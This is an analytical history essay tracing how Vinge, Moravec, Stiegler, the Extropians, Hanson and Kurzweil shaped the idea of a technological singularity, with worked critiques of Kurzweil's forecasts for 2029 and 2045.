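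Vinge returned to this argument in 2012, and it is the closest he came to giving a reason for linking immortality with the singularity. A very long life needs a growing mind, growth requires intelligence amplification, and enough amplification produces a superhuman intelligence. He said that for people who think in terms of amplification, "it does all fit". The connection holds only for enormous lifespans, since he thought people could probably live a thousand years without a singularity. He also doubted that the original person would survive the growth, and compared that person to a zygote, the single cell from which each human develops. In his comparison, a person may understand their zygote as well as it ever understood itself, but the zygote would not understand the person very well.

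Vinge went further in his 1993 paper, where he expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech or writing allow. He asked what would happen when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when a self could grow or shrink to suit a problem. This prospect troubled him because it undermined the idea of a separate, lasting self. He called these "essential features of strong superhumanity and the Singularity", though describing them is hard to reconcile with the claim that people must discard their models of the future. Vinge was not describing uploading, since he did not propose to scan a particular person's brain and run the copy on a computer. Still, the paper included enhancement, immortality and the copying of minds in its discussion of the singularity.

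Enhancement also weakens the prediction limit. Moravec had objected in 1982 that if people become more intelligent along with their machines, they may understand what happens. Vinge conceded in 2008 that the unintelligibility he had claimed might then be a "moot point". By 2012 he was saying that the world after the singularity would be unintelligible to present-day people, but not to those who had enhanced themselves.

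### Whether the term came from von Neumann

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in the 1993 paper. He called it a paraphrase, but still wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Von Neumann appeared to him to be thinking of normal progress, while for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhuman minds, he expected a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

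Vinge compared his idea with von Neumann's again in a January 2001 interview in the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes. By then he saw more in common between them. He said von Neumann had meant that progress would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, which was similar to his own view. Ulam's sentence does not go that far, so the unknowability is Vinge's reading. Vinge insisted that the cause was different, because in his version technology creates something smarter than humans.

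In 2008 Vinge added that von Neumann's vision depended on his own, because progress too fast for people to understand probably wouldn't happen unless they made or became something smarter than humans. Acceleration had a smaller part in Vinge's account, which required exponential growth in hardware to continue only long enough to create "our post-human successors" (Vinge, 2005, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*).

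Vinge told *Locus* that the word occurred to him on the panel in 1982, and that he looked for precursors when NASA asked him for a talk in 1992 or 1993. By his account, then, he found Ulam's sentence a decade after he began using the word. Popular accounts instead often trace the term from von Neumann to Vinge.

Vinge's 1983 column is consistent with the view that he did not borrow "singularity" from Ulam. In it he explains the word by comparison with a black hole, whereas Ulam's "essential singularity" is a term from the mathematics of functions. Vinge was a mathematician and might well have kept the mathematical phrase if he had borrowed from Ulam.

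But this is Vinge's memory of a remark he made nineteen years before the *Locus* interview, and when he dated the remark in 2012, he qualified the date with "I think". The obituary appeared in the bulletin of the American Mathematical Society, where a mathematician could easily have read it and forgotten the source of the phrase, though there is no evidence that Vinge did. Most likely, he coined the term independently and named a distinguished forerunner in 1993. Ulam's sentence is still the earlier use of "singularity" for a turning point that technology brings about, but it probably did not inspire Vinge's use.

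The dictionary record supports part of this. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives the 1983 column as its earliest citation, with a request for older ones. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's own list of his essays, calls the column "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". A dictionary of printed uses can't confirm or refute what he said on a panel in 1982. The entry also doesn't settle the question of von Neumann, because it first defines the word as the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society, which would fit Ulam's 1958 sentence, and mentions AI only afterward. It includes that conversation only through Vinge's 2001 description.

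The blog post *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2012) says the term was used "for the very first time" in its modern technological context on the *Omni* page. The dictionary agrees as far as print is concerned, but the passage it quotes has "a kind of singularity", without "technological". Vinge said he had used the full phrase on the 1982 panel, and he put it in the title of the 1993 paper.

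General dictionaries were slow to add the new sense. In February 2010 Jeff Prucher, editor of the science fiction dictionary *Brave New Words*, wrote in a mailing-list post, *Singularity* (Prucher, 2010), that as far as he knew only his book and Wiktionary had it. The *Oxford English Dictionary* did not include it.

Fiction writers had begun to change the meaning much earlier. The dictionary's second citation, from a story by Marc Stiegler in the April 1989 issue of *Analog*, defines Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort of keeping up overwhelms people. The definition credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge" but leaves out superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the idea.

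## Uploading and enhancement join the word before Kurzweil, 1986 to 1999

Others connected uploading and enhancement to the singularity before Kurzweil did, although many people first encountered all three in his books. In 1989, a science fiction magazine printed a story about "Singularity" in which a woman accepts one enhancement after another. Vinge's 1993 paper described enhancement as a route to superhuman intelligence. By 1998, people arguing online about Vinge's concept were listing uploading among the possible meanings of the word.

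Vinge supplied the word, but Eric Drexler and Hans Moravec proposed much of the technology. Drexler, an American engineer, popularized nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described building things with molecule-sized machines that place atoms one at a time. He expected some of these machines to repair living cells from inside, which could stop ageing and might even revive patients frozen after death. Machines smaller than a cell could also, in principle, inspect or alter every neuron in a brain. According to Vinge, Drexler also expected superhuman intelligences in the near future, but argued that people could confine them and use their results safely.

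### Moravec's robot surgeon

Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist who had objected to the word "singularity" in 1982, described uploading in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988). He adapted the book as an article, *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), in which he calls the process "transmigration".

Moravec wanted to get the mind out of the brain because he expected machines to surpass people. Some of his contemporaries hoped to live long enough to explore the universe for ages, but he thought a long life would lose much of its point if they had to spend it listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. Genetic engineering might improve the brain, but neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, while computer components of the 1980s already switched billions of times. Transplanting a living brain into a robot would remove the body's limits but would not make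 the brain more intelligent.

The patient in his procedure is awake, with only the skull anaesthetized, and a computer powerful enough to match a human brain stands beside the operating table. It then goes as follows:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres, mapping their chemistry and recording the pulses that pass between neurons.
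2. From these measurements, and a thorough knowledge of how human brains are built, the surgeon writes a program that models the layer and starts it on the computer.
3. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue. The surgeon compares the two sets of outputs and adjusts the program until they almost always agree.
4. The patient presses a button. While it is down, electrodes in the hand override the tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases it several times and should notice no difference.
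5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the layer, which no longer has any effect, and moves on to the one below.

Once the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand, and the old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient wakes in a new body.

The patient stays conscious throughout, so there is no moment at which one person obviously ends and a copy begins. But pressing the button can't show whether the experience itself has changed, because the program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did, and the patient would report no difference either way. A few presses also can't show that the program would learn or form memories as the tissue would have.

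In another essay, *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec described a version that replaces clumps of about 100 neurons at a time. One alternative he offered "for the squeamish" was to scan the whole brain at once. Another was a computer worn like a pair of glasses, which would study its owner for a lifetime, learn to imitate them and take over when they died. The glasses would produce an imitation and not an emulation under the stricter test that Zanichelli and colleagues now apply, as would the language model trained on a diary.

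Moravec took one more method from Vinge's 1981 story *True Names*, in which an old woman with advancing senility writes programs to replace her failing abilities. She hopes to finish before she dies, so she can live on in the computer network. Vinge had therefore written about moving a mind into a computer before he first called anything a singularity.

Moravec answered the objection that an upload would be somebody else by arguing that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the matter carrying them is "mere jelly". On this view, two copies made at the same instant are one person. Destroying one of them immediately kills nobody, but destroying one after they have lived separately for a year is murder. Moravec admitted that it was as hard to say when the copies become two people as when a fetus becomes a person.

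Moravec thought uploaded people could think a thousand times faster, keep backups against accidents and travel as a laser signal. They could also merge memories, and he expected that in the long run they would mostly remember things that had happened to others. In 1993 Vinge was concerned about copied and merged selves, which Moravec had described four years earlier.

*After Life* contains all five claims that people now group under the word "singularity", though it never uses the word. Moravec expected progress to accelerate greatly once machines equalled human minds. Those machines would design still smarter ones, and their projects were "completely inconceivable" in 1989. He connected uploading to the other claims by arguing that people would have a reason to upload if they did not want to be left behind. That reason does not show that uploading would work or be ready in time.

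### Moravec's estimate of the computing power

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which scientists understood better than any other large part of the nervous system. About a million fibres carry its results to the brain, each reporting some ten times a second. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so

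1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

This was roughly the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10 trillion instructions per second.

The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century. At that rate, he wrote, a supercomputer would reach the target in a little over twenty years, around 2010, and a personal computer in forty, around 2030. The supercomputer estimate is slightly optimistic, because closing a 10,000-fold gap at that rate takes nearly 27 years. Replacing the compromise factor with 1,000 or 100,000 would move either date by less than seven years.

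These dates are for machines that can match people, and *After Life* gives no date for the surgery. The estimate may not apply to the surgery, because Moravec's 100 instructions came from efficient programs that did the retina's job without copying its cells. The surgeon's program must reproduce the signals of one particular piece of tissue, which could take far more computing. Kirkus Reviews quoted a forecast from *Mind Children* that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, but that isn't a forecast of uploading either.

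Vinge's 1993 paper also cited Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years, which most participants in the Thinking Machines workshop accepted.

### The word and the ideas meet, 1989 to 1997

The word first clearly appears alongside human enhancement in the work of Marc Stiegler, an American science fiction writer. In January 1989 the magazine *Analog* ran his nonfiction article "Hypermedia and the Singularity", according to the bibliography site Author Wars. His story "The Gentle Seduction" followed in the April issue. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites that issue for a loose definition of Singularity as change too fast to keep up with.

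The story's main character works with trees and feels no attraction to technology. Leveau-Vallier (2016) describes how headbands, nanobots, rejuvenation and immortality enter her life one at a time in *The Gentle Seduction*. Each worries her until she tries it, and then "it just didn't seem to matter". Similarly, Moravec had told Vinge in 1982 that people who took part in the change would find it smooth. A character in the story expects Singularity to be at least a hundred years away. The publisher's description of Stiegler's 1990 collection, also called *The Gentle Seduction*, attributes humanity's transformation to nanotechnology. Vinge's word, Drexler's machines and human immortality had therefore appeared together in print ten years before Kurzweil's 1999 book.

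Many of the people who took up this mixture were Extropians, a group that formed in California in the late 1980s and favoured radical life extension, human enhancement and free markets. They ran a magazine, *Extropy*, and a busy email list. The group's glossary credits one member, Mark Plus, with coining "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. The glossary was written later, so the date relies on the group's memory. If the date is right, there was already a word for believers two years before Vinge's NASA paper. The definition does not require belief in uploading.

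By spring 1994 the word was familiar enough to joke about. The dictionary quotes a writer in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* who described an illness whose victims talk excitedly about "the 'Singularity'" and think it pointless to work in doomed industries such as microelectronics. In the same year Tom McKendree drew a presentation slide that showed one technology giving way to the next at ever shorter intervals. Stewart Brand later reproduced the slide in a book chapter. It shows only acceleration and doesn't include machine minds or uploads.

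Moravec's story of the surgeon was also circulating. In October 1994 Joe Strout put up a web page, *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, which retold it for a general audience. Strout called the operation a "neat idea" but added that the complications "boggle the mind".

The economist Robin Hanson took uploading more seriously as a forecast. In his essay "If Uploads Come First", which *Extropy* published in 1994, he asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they understood intelligence well enough to program it. Vinge had said nobody could describe such a world, but Hanson applied ordinary economic arguments about supply and wages to it. Copying an upload would be quick and cheap, so the number of uploads could rise very fast and their wages would fall. Total wealth would still grow, and Hanson thought people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than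 to try to hold them back.

*The Spike* (1997), a full-length book by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, brought the subject to general readers. Broderick preferred to call the singularity "the Spike" because an exponential curve resembles a spike. He wrote on the second page, which the dictionary quotes, that a technological singularity is expected "around 2050, or maybe even 2030". A year later, in the debate on Vinge's concept, he used nearly the same sentence but gave 2020 as the early date. In a later edition (Broderick, 2001), he described a February 1995 talk in which Vinge told a computing society in San Diego that exponential growth in any one process must eventually level off. For Broderick, the attractions of the singularity included rewriting one's DNA, escaping death and having an augmented mind to guide the work.

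### The 1998 debate on Vinge's concept

By then Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined any part of it properly. To correct this, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, in up to 1,500 words each, for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He told the Extropians about the plan in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen of those invited contributed, but Good, Drexler, Moravec and Minsky did not. Vinge answered each comment, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Eight of the comments later appeared in a book, credited to Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

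Hanson published the full list of people he invited, and Kurzweil is not on it. The list reflects one editor's choices, but it suggests that the people who argued about the singularity in 1998 did not yet consider him one of its main theorists.

Vinge reduced his concept to two claims: that creating superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He said that nothing had to become infinite, and agreed that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggested otherwise.

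Several commentators doubted that change would be sudden. Hanson argued that people find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain in intelligence may be harder to achieve. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had become harder too. Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, thought that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", most likely from closer integration of people with machines, and looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself.

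The commentators most often criticized Vinge's claim that the world after the singularity would be unknowable. This surprised him, because in his earlier conversations people had usually doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human at all. Hanson rejected the comparison of humans to goldfish. He argued that a goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly, while humans can and already have sciences of mind that cover many kinds of mind besides their own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well. He also thought that people could make some predictions from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence.

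Vinge had no decisive reply. He kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but said that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more moderate picture plausible. Human beings are conscious of only a small part of what their minds do. A superhuman mind might likewise have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's, with a vastly more capable unconscious that gave it extraordinarily good intuitions. People could imagine such a creature fairly well. Hanson replied that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and that the main remaining question was how soon and how fast the change would come.

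Enhancement raised a different difficulty. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, pointed out that the people causing the change would be revising their ideas as it happened, and saw no reason why they should lose track of it. In the open discussion, Michael Lorrey went further, arguing that if people's intelligence rises as they approach the singularity, they will see farther ahead at every stage, so the singularity will recede like a horizon and nobody will ever reach it. Vinge agreed on 19 September that "horizon" would be the more accurate word for a person who became greater than human. He still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" implies that the same person is there before and after, which he doubted would be true of so large a change. So by 1998 Vinge had already made the concession about enhanced people that he repeated in 2008 and 2012.

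Uploading came into the debate in two ways. First, it was already part of one meaning of "singularity" seven years before *The Singularity Is Near*. Broderick reported that Anders Sandberg had sorted the singularity into three kinds: a limit on prediction, the point at which progress begins to slow, and the "Transcension", a change in which people become something unknowable through augmentation or uploading. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version because it was so overwhelming that it tended to end discussion.

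Bostrom treated uploading as a possible cause of the singularity. If hardware became fast enough but nobody could write the software for a superintelligence, people might upload outstanding human brains and run them at high speed. He thought direct methods of building AI would probably succeed first. Vinge liked the proposal because it avoided most arguments that machine intelligence is impossible, but he said that faster uploads would be only weakly superhuman and that even immortality would not take them beyond the limits of the original mind. On 15 September, Vinge ranked a very sudden singularity in distributed computer systems as the most likely outcome, followed by a failure to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third, and he did not list uploading.

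None of the commentators argued that a singularity must include uploading, or that uploading would inevitably produce one. They did not agree on a date either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most enthusiastic of them, had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target, not a prediction.

Hanson had chosen Vinge's version because he thought it specific enough to hold people's attention, but he found that many participants preferred to discuss their own versions. On 16 September he gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle" to the list and concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

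## How Kurzweil took up the word and dated the event, 1990 to 2005

Ray Kurzweil began forecasting for commercial reasons. He had developed a flatbed scanner, a reading machine for the blind and speech recognition software, and he thought most inventors failed because they finished a workable product at the wrong time. In a talk that the website Edge published on 24 March 2001, Kurzweil explained that he had started to model how fast computing, memory and communications were improving so that he could time his products to the market. The interest "took on a life of its own", and he extended the models to cover the whole twenty-first century.

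Kurzweil had already published a prize-winning book about AI by 1998, when Hanson did not include him among the people invited to discuss Vinge's singularity. Kurzweil did not make the word "singularity" central to his work until 2001.

### From intelligent machines to "the Singularity"

MIT Press published that first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, in 1990. Kurzweil later said that it ended with the "spectre" of machines matching human intelligence sometime between 2020 and 2050, and that he found it difficult to see beyond that point.

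Kurzweil's next book on the subject, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), went much further, with a chapter each on the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The summary of the 2099 chapter describes "a strong trend toward a merger" of human thinking with machine intelligence, after which no clear distinction between people and computers remains. The chapter summaries contain most of what he later called the singularity, but they don't use the word. Two admirers, Michael Beight and Steven Reddell, wrote the lines about "the Event Horizon of the Singularity" that open one digital copy of the book, and added them some years later.

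Early in 2001 Kurzweil's new website, KurzweilAI.net, carried a summary of a planned book called "The Singularity Is Near". In February the site also republished Vinge's 1993 paper, the main source of the word. On 24 February J. R. Molloy (2001) copied the whole summary to a mailing list, in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, in case it disappeared from the internet. Kurzweil's (2001) essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* opens with nearly the same text. Both include a promise of $40 trillion to the reader, for reading "this précis" in the summary and "this essay" in the essay. The essay is usually dated March 2001, although one later copy is dated January.

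In the essay, Kurzweil defined the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In the Edge talk he called it a merger between human and machine intelligence, applying Vinge's word to the merger he had described in his 1999 book.

| Work | Central event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) | Machines match human intelligence | 2020 to 2050 |
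| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | Strong trend towards a merger of people and machines | 2099 |
| Edge talk (2001) | "The Singularity", described as a merger | Just before 2050 |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | "The Singularity", described as the culmination of the merger | 2045 |

Kurzweil's date for the merger seems to have moved half a century earlier between 1999 and 2005. The two dates may not be strictly comparable, since the 1999 chapter describes how things stand in 2099 and the trend could have started long before. Kurzweil said in the Edge talk that he had basically kept his original range of dates for human-level machines, but he no longer regarded their arrival as the end point.

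### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In the 2001 essay, he reasoned as follows:

1. An evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so its rate of progress rises exponentially.
2. As the process becomes more effective, it attracts more resources, and the rate of exponential growth itself begins to grow.
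3. Biological evolution is one such process, and technology continues it.
4. Any single method, or "paradigm", grows exponentially only until it has exhausted its potential. Another then replaces it, and the overall growth goes on.

Computing was his main example. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the twentieth century on a chart where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The line curved upwards because the doubling time had shortened. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. This growth had continued through five paradigms, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He expected the fifth, the shrinking of transistors on flat chips, to end by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

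He also gave a mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power available. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, at a rate r, the equation becomes

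dW/dt = k·e^(rt)·W

where k collects the constants. With W0 for the starting level, the solution is

W = W0·exp[(k/r)(e^(rt) − 1)]

This is an exponential inside an exponential, which Kurzweil calls "double exponential" growth.

The 2001 essay states this solution incorrectly. Its final formula raises a constant to a multiple of t, then raises the result to another multiple of t. The exponents multiply, so the formula amounts to a constant raised to a multiple of t², which grows much more slowly than a double exponential. The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives a double exponential instead. The mistake didn't affect Kurzweil's dates, because he took them from a separate double exponential curve fitted to the 49 machines.

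A more serious weakness is the assumption that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. Kurzweil considered it conservative, since independent improvements multiply one another. But Hanson had argued in 1998 that people make the easiest improvements first. If, for example, computing power rises only with the square root of knowledge, four times the knowledge gives twice the power. With constant spending, knowledge then grows with the square of time rather than exponentially. The feedback that Kurzweil describes is real, but whether it produces exponential growth depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. That can be determined only by measurement, and Kurzweil's measurements for computing were good.

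### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

The best-known consequence of the law is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) still quotes the figure to explain what Kurzweil means by exponential change. It follows from his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He doesn't set out the sum, but one can reproduce it by counting each decade at the rate it reaches in its final year:

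10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This is too generous, because the rate reaches each of those values only at the end of the decade. If it rises continuously, the total is

(10/ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Kurzweil's other figures suggest that he did count in this way. In 2005 he put the progress of the whole twentieth century at about 20 years at the 2000 rate, and 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512) is almost exactly 20. When a Nobel laureate on a panel with him said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that a century of progress at the current rate would take only 25 calendar years. Counting each period at its closing rate, two and a half decades give 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress, whereas continuous growth would take about 30 calendar years to reach that total. These differences are small relative to his claim, and by either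 method the twenty-first century has about 1,000 times the progress of the twentieth.

The estimate that progress doubles every decade matters far more. Kurzweil (2005) supported it in an endnote to *The Singularity Is Near*, using the time that new communications technologies took to reach a quarter of the American population. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the World Wide Web 7. Between the mobile phone and the Web, the adoption time fell by 7.4 per cent a year, a rate that halves it in about nine years.

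Over the 94 years from radio to the Web, however, adoption time fell by an average of only 1.6 per cent a year. If the rate of progress rose by 1.6 per cent a year throughout the twenty-first century, the result would be about 250 years of progress. Kurzweil had a reason for using the latest figure, since adoption time had fallen more steeply with each new invention. But his figure of 20,000 years then depends on comparing two products. The Web also had the advantage of spreading over telephone lines and computers that many people already had. How quickly people adopt a communications service is at best a rough guide to how fast technology as a whole advances.

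### Human-level AI by 2029

To date human-level AI, Kurzweil first estimated how much computing a brain does. His 2001 figure was

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second

In 2005 he used a figure of 10^16 calculations a second, which he thought would be enough to reproduce what the brain does. Simulating the finer behaviour of every connection might take 10^19. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations a second by around 2020, and thought the software would take about a decade longer. He therefore expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges question a hidden correspondent and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine.

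Replacing 10^16 with 10^19 makes the task a thousand times larger, which requires only ten more doublings. At one doubling a year, the hardware would arrive around 2030 instead of 2020. A large mistake about the brain would therefore change the hardware date relatively little, as was also true of Moravec's date.

The decade Kurzweil gave for software is much less well supported. He expected researchers to find the brain's methods by studying it in detail. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that working models followed soon after the data. He predicted a detailed understanding of every region of the brain within two decades. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, objects that this shows software developing fast in some sense, but never measures its progress in years or compares it with hardware's. Understanding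 of the brain also needn't grow in proportion to the data about it.

AI has since advanced by another route. Language models learn mainly from huge amounts of text, and nobody had to decode the brain to build them. Kurzweil did see this possibility in 2001, when he described neural networks that would learn to read and then work through the world's books and journals. He expected computers to be reading on their own by the 2010s. But he considered copying the brain's design the "most compelling" way to get the software.

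In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to charity. Under the rules, three judges each interview the computer and three human competitors, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. It must also do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank everyone by how human they seem.

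In late 2026 the 2029 forecast looks stronger than the argument Kurzweil gave for it. The best AI systems outperform most specialists in much of mathematics and programming, though they still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test in which judges talked to a person and a machine for five minutes and then had to say which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character, 73 per cent of the time. This doesn't win the bet for Kurzweil, because the bet calls for two hours of conversation, and Kapor can't win before the end of 2029.

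Even a clear win for Kurzweil would not quite establish human-level AI. He wrote that no set of tricks could pass a properly designed Turing test without fully human intelligence, but this is an assumption about the test. He also accepted that an intelligent machine could fail the test. For example, a program that answers hard questions instantly would have to hide its speed to pass.

### The singularity in 2045

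Kurzweil put the singularity about sixteen years after human-level AI. His calculation, in a short passage of the 2005 book headed "Setting a Date for the Singularity", compares the computing power that the world adds each year with the power of all human brains:

1. Ten billion people at 10^16 calculations a second each make 10^26 for humanity.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy at least 10^17 calculations a second.
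3. The world will by then spend $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. It will therefore add at least 10^26 calculations a second every year, as much as all human brains together.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26. The same spending will then add 10^35 a year, a billion times the power of all human brains.

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, not the early 2030s, because he thought human intelligence would not expand profoundly until the billionfold increase.

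Kurzweil gave no reason for setting the threshold at a billion times humanity. AI Impacts asks why producing humanity's worth of computing every year in the 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 between about 2032 and 2045 takes 30 doublings, or one every five months. At that pace, a threshold of a million times humanity would have put the singularity at around 2041, and a thousand times at around 2036.

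The date also depends on the second level of exponential growth. If computing per dollar kept doubling once a year, as Kurzweil said it was doing in 2005, a billionfold rise would take 30 years, and the threshold would not be reached until about 2062. His higher estimate for the early 2030s, which allowed for specialized chips and borrowed time on other people's computers, was 10^20 calculations a second for $1,000. From there, yearly doubling would reach 10^26 in about 2052.

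AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the computers made in one year with all the brains alive, when he should have counted all the computers in use. This makes little difference, because when computing power doubles every few months, the newest machines supply most of the total. A bigger problem is that the calculation measures only hardware. A billion times as many calculations a second would mean a billion times as much intelligence only if the software could use them, and nobody has a scale of intelligence to check the claim against.

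In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. He later applied the same figure to people, saying in an interview reported in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* that they would multiply their own effective intelligence a billionfold "by merging with the intelligence we have created". He calculated the date only from how much computing money will buy, so it does not depend on anyone putting a computer in their brain.

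### Von Neumann's remark, shortened and reinterpreted

Kurzweil used Ulam's 1958 sentence to link his theory to a distinguished predecessor. His version of the sentence, in "The Six Epochs," the opening chapter of his 2005 book, differs from Ulam's in three ways.

First, Kurzweil wrote that von Neumann "was quoted as saying" the words, although his endnote correctly describes the sentence as von Neumann "paraphrased by Stanislaw Ulam". A reader who skips the notes would not learn that it is a paraphrase. The 2001 essay introduces the words in the same way.

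Kurzweil also shortened Ulam's sentence, which said that the conversation concerned accelerating technology "and changes in the mode of human life". He replaced the quoted words with an ellipsis, so in his version only technology approaches the singularity. The omitted words are the only ones in the sentence that could suggest a change in human beings themselves, and so the closest to Kurzweil's own idea of a merger of humans and technology.

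The third change is in the interpretation. Kurzweil wrote that von Neumann had observed that human progress is exponential (it repeatedly multiplies by a constant) and that exponential growth starts almost unnoticeably, then becomes explosive after the "knee of the curve". Ulam's sentence contains neither observation. "Ever accelerating" describes any growth that keeps getting faster, including growth with the square of time, and the knee is only an effect of the chart's scale. An exponential also has no singularity, so Kurzweil's reading implies that von Neumann, a leading mathematician, chose the wrong mathematical term.

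The same chapter quotes Good's argument for an intelligence explosion but stops at "the last invention that man need ever make", omitting his condition that the machine be docile.

Kurzweil credited Good, Moravec, Broderick and Vinge for the idea. In 2001 he traced Vinge's use of the word to the 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, but by 2005 he had found an earlier use in the 1983 *Omni* column.

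### "The culmination of the merger"

Kurzweil gives his best-known definition a page before the von Neumann quotation. He wrote that the singularity "will represent the culmination of the merger of our biological thinking and existence" with technology, and that afterwards there would be no distinction between human and machine. The book's jacket goes further and calls the merging "the essence of the Singularity". Vinge had used almost the same words in 1993 to say that the essence was superhumanity.

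Kurzweil was inconsistent about this. On the first page of the chapter, he describes the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he doesn't mention a merger. In a set of questions and answers about the book, when asked whether the merger was the singularity, he replied, "No, that's just the precursor." There, he says the singularity begins when machine intelligence improves itself so quickly that unenhanced people can't follow, which is close to Vinge's meaning.

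Kurzweil used the merger to answer critics who said that progress couldn't keep accelerating because people would eventually be unable to think fast enough to keep up. He agreed that unenhanced people would fall behind. But he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, so that a year for them would be like a millennium. They would use the time to make themselves more intelligent still. Minds that were not mainly biological would therefore keep progress accelerating.

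He expected these minds to begin as additions to human brains. He argued that biological intelligence has a fixed capacity, while the machine part would at least double in power every year. If an implant began with a millionth of the brain's power, it would equal the brain after 20 doublings and be a thousand times more powerful after ten more. Most of a person's thinking would then take place in the machine. Kurzweil forecast the timetable for such implants separately, but this arithmetic is why he thought even a modest start would lead to a merger.

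The merger also changed what the singularity meant for people. Vinge had expected the human era to end, but Kurzweil wrote that the civilization after 2045 would still be human, because "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". This uses the word "human" generously, and he admitted that its meaning would move beyond its biological origins. The merger also weakened the prediction limit. Kurzweil found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the event horizon, and thought people could already say meaningful things about life after it. By 1998 Vinge had conceded that the limit might not hold for enhanced people. Kurzweil made this exception central, since he expected most of his readers to have the chance to become enhanced.

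Kurzweil also gave the word "Singularitarian" a more personal meaning. In 2000, Yudkowsky had redefined the Extropians' term to mean someone who works to bring a singularity about. Kurzweil used it for a person who understands the coming changes and has reflected on their implications "for his or her own life".

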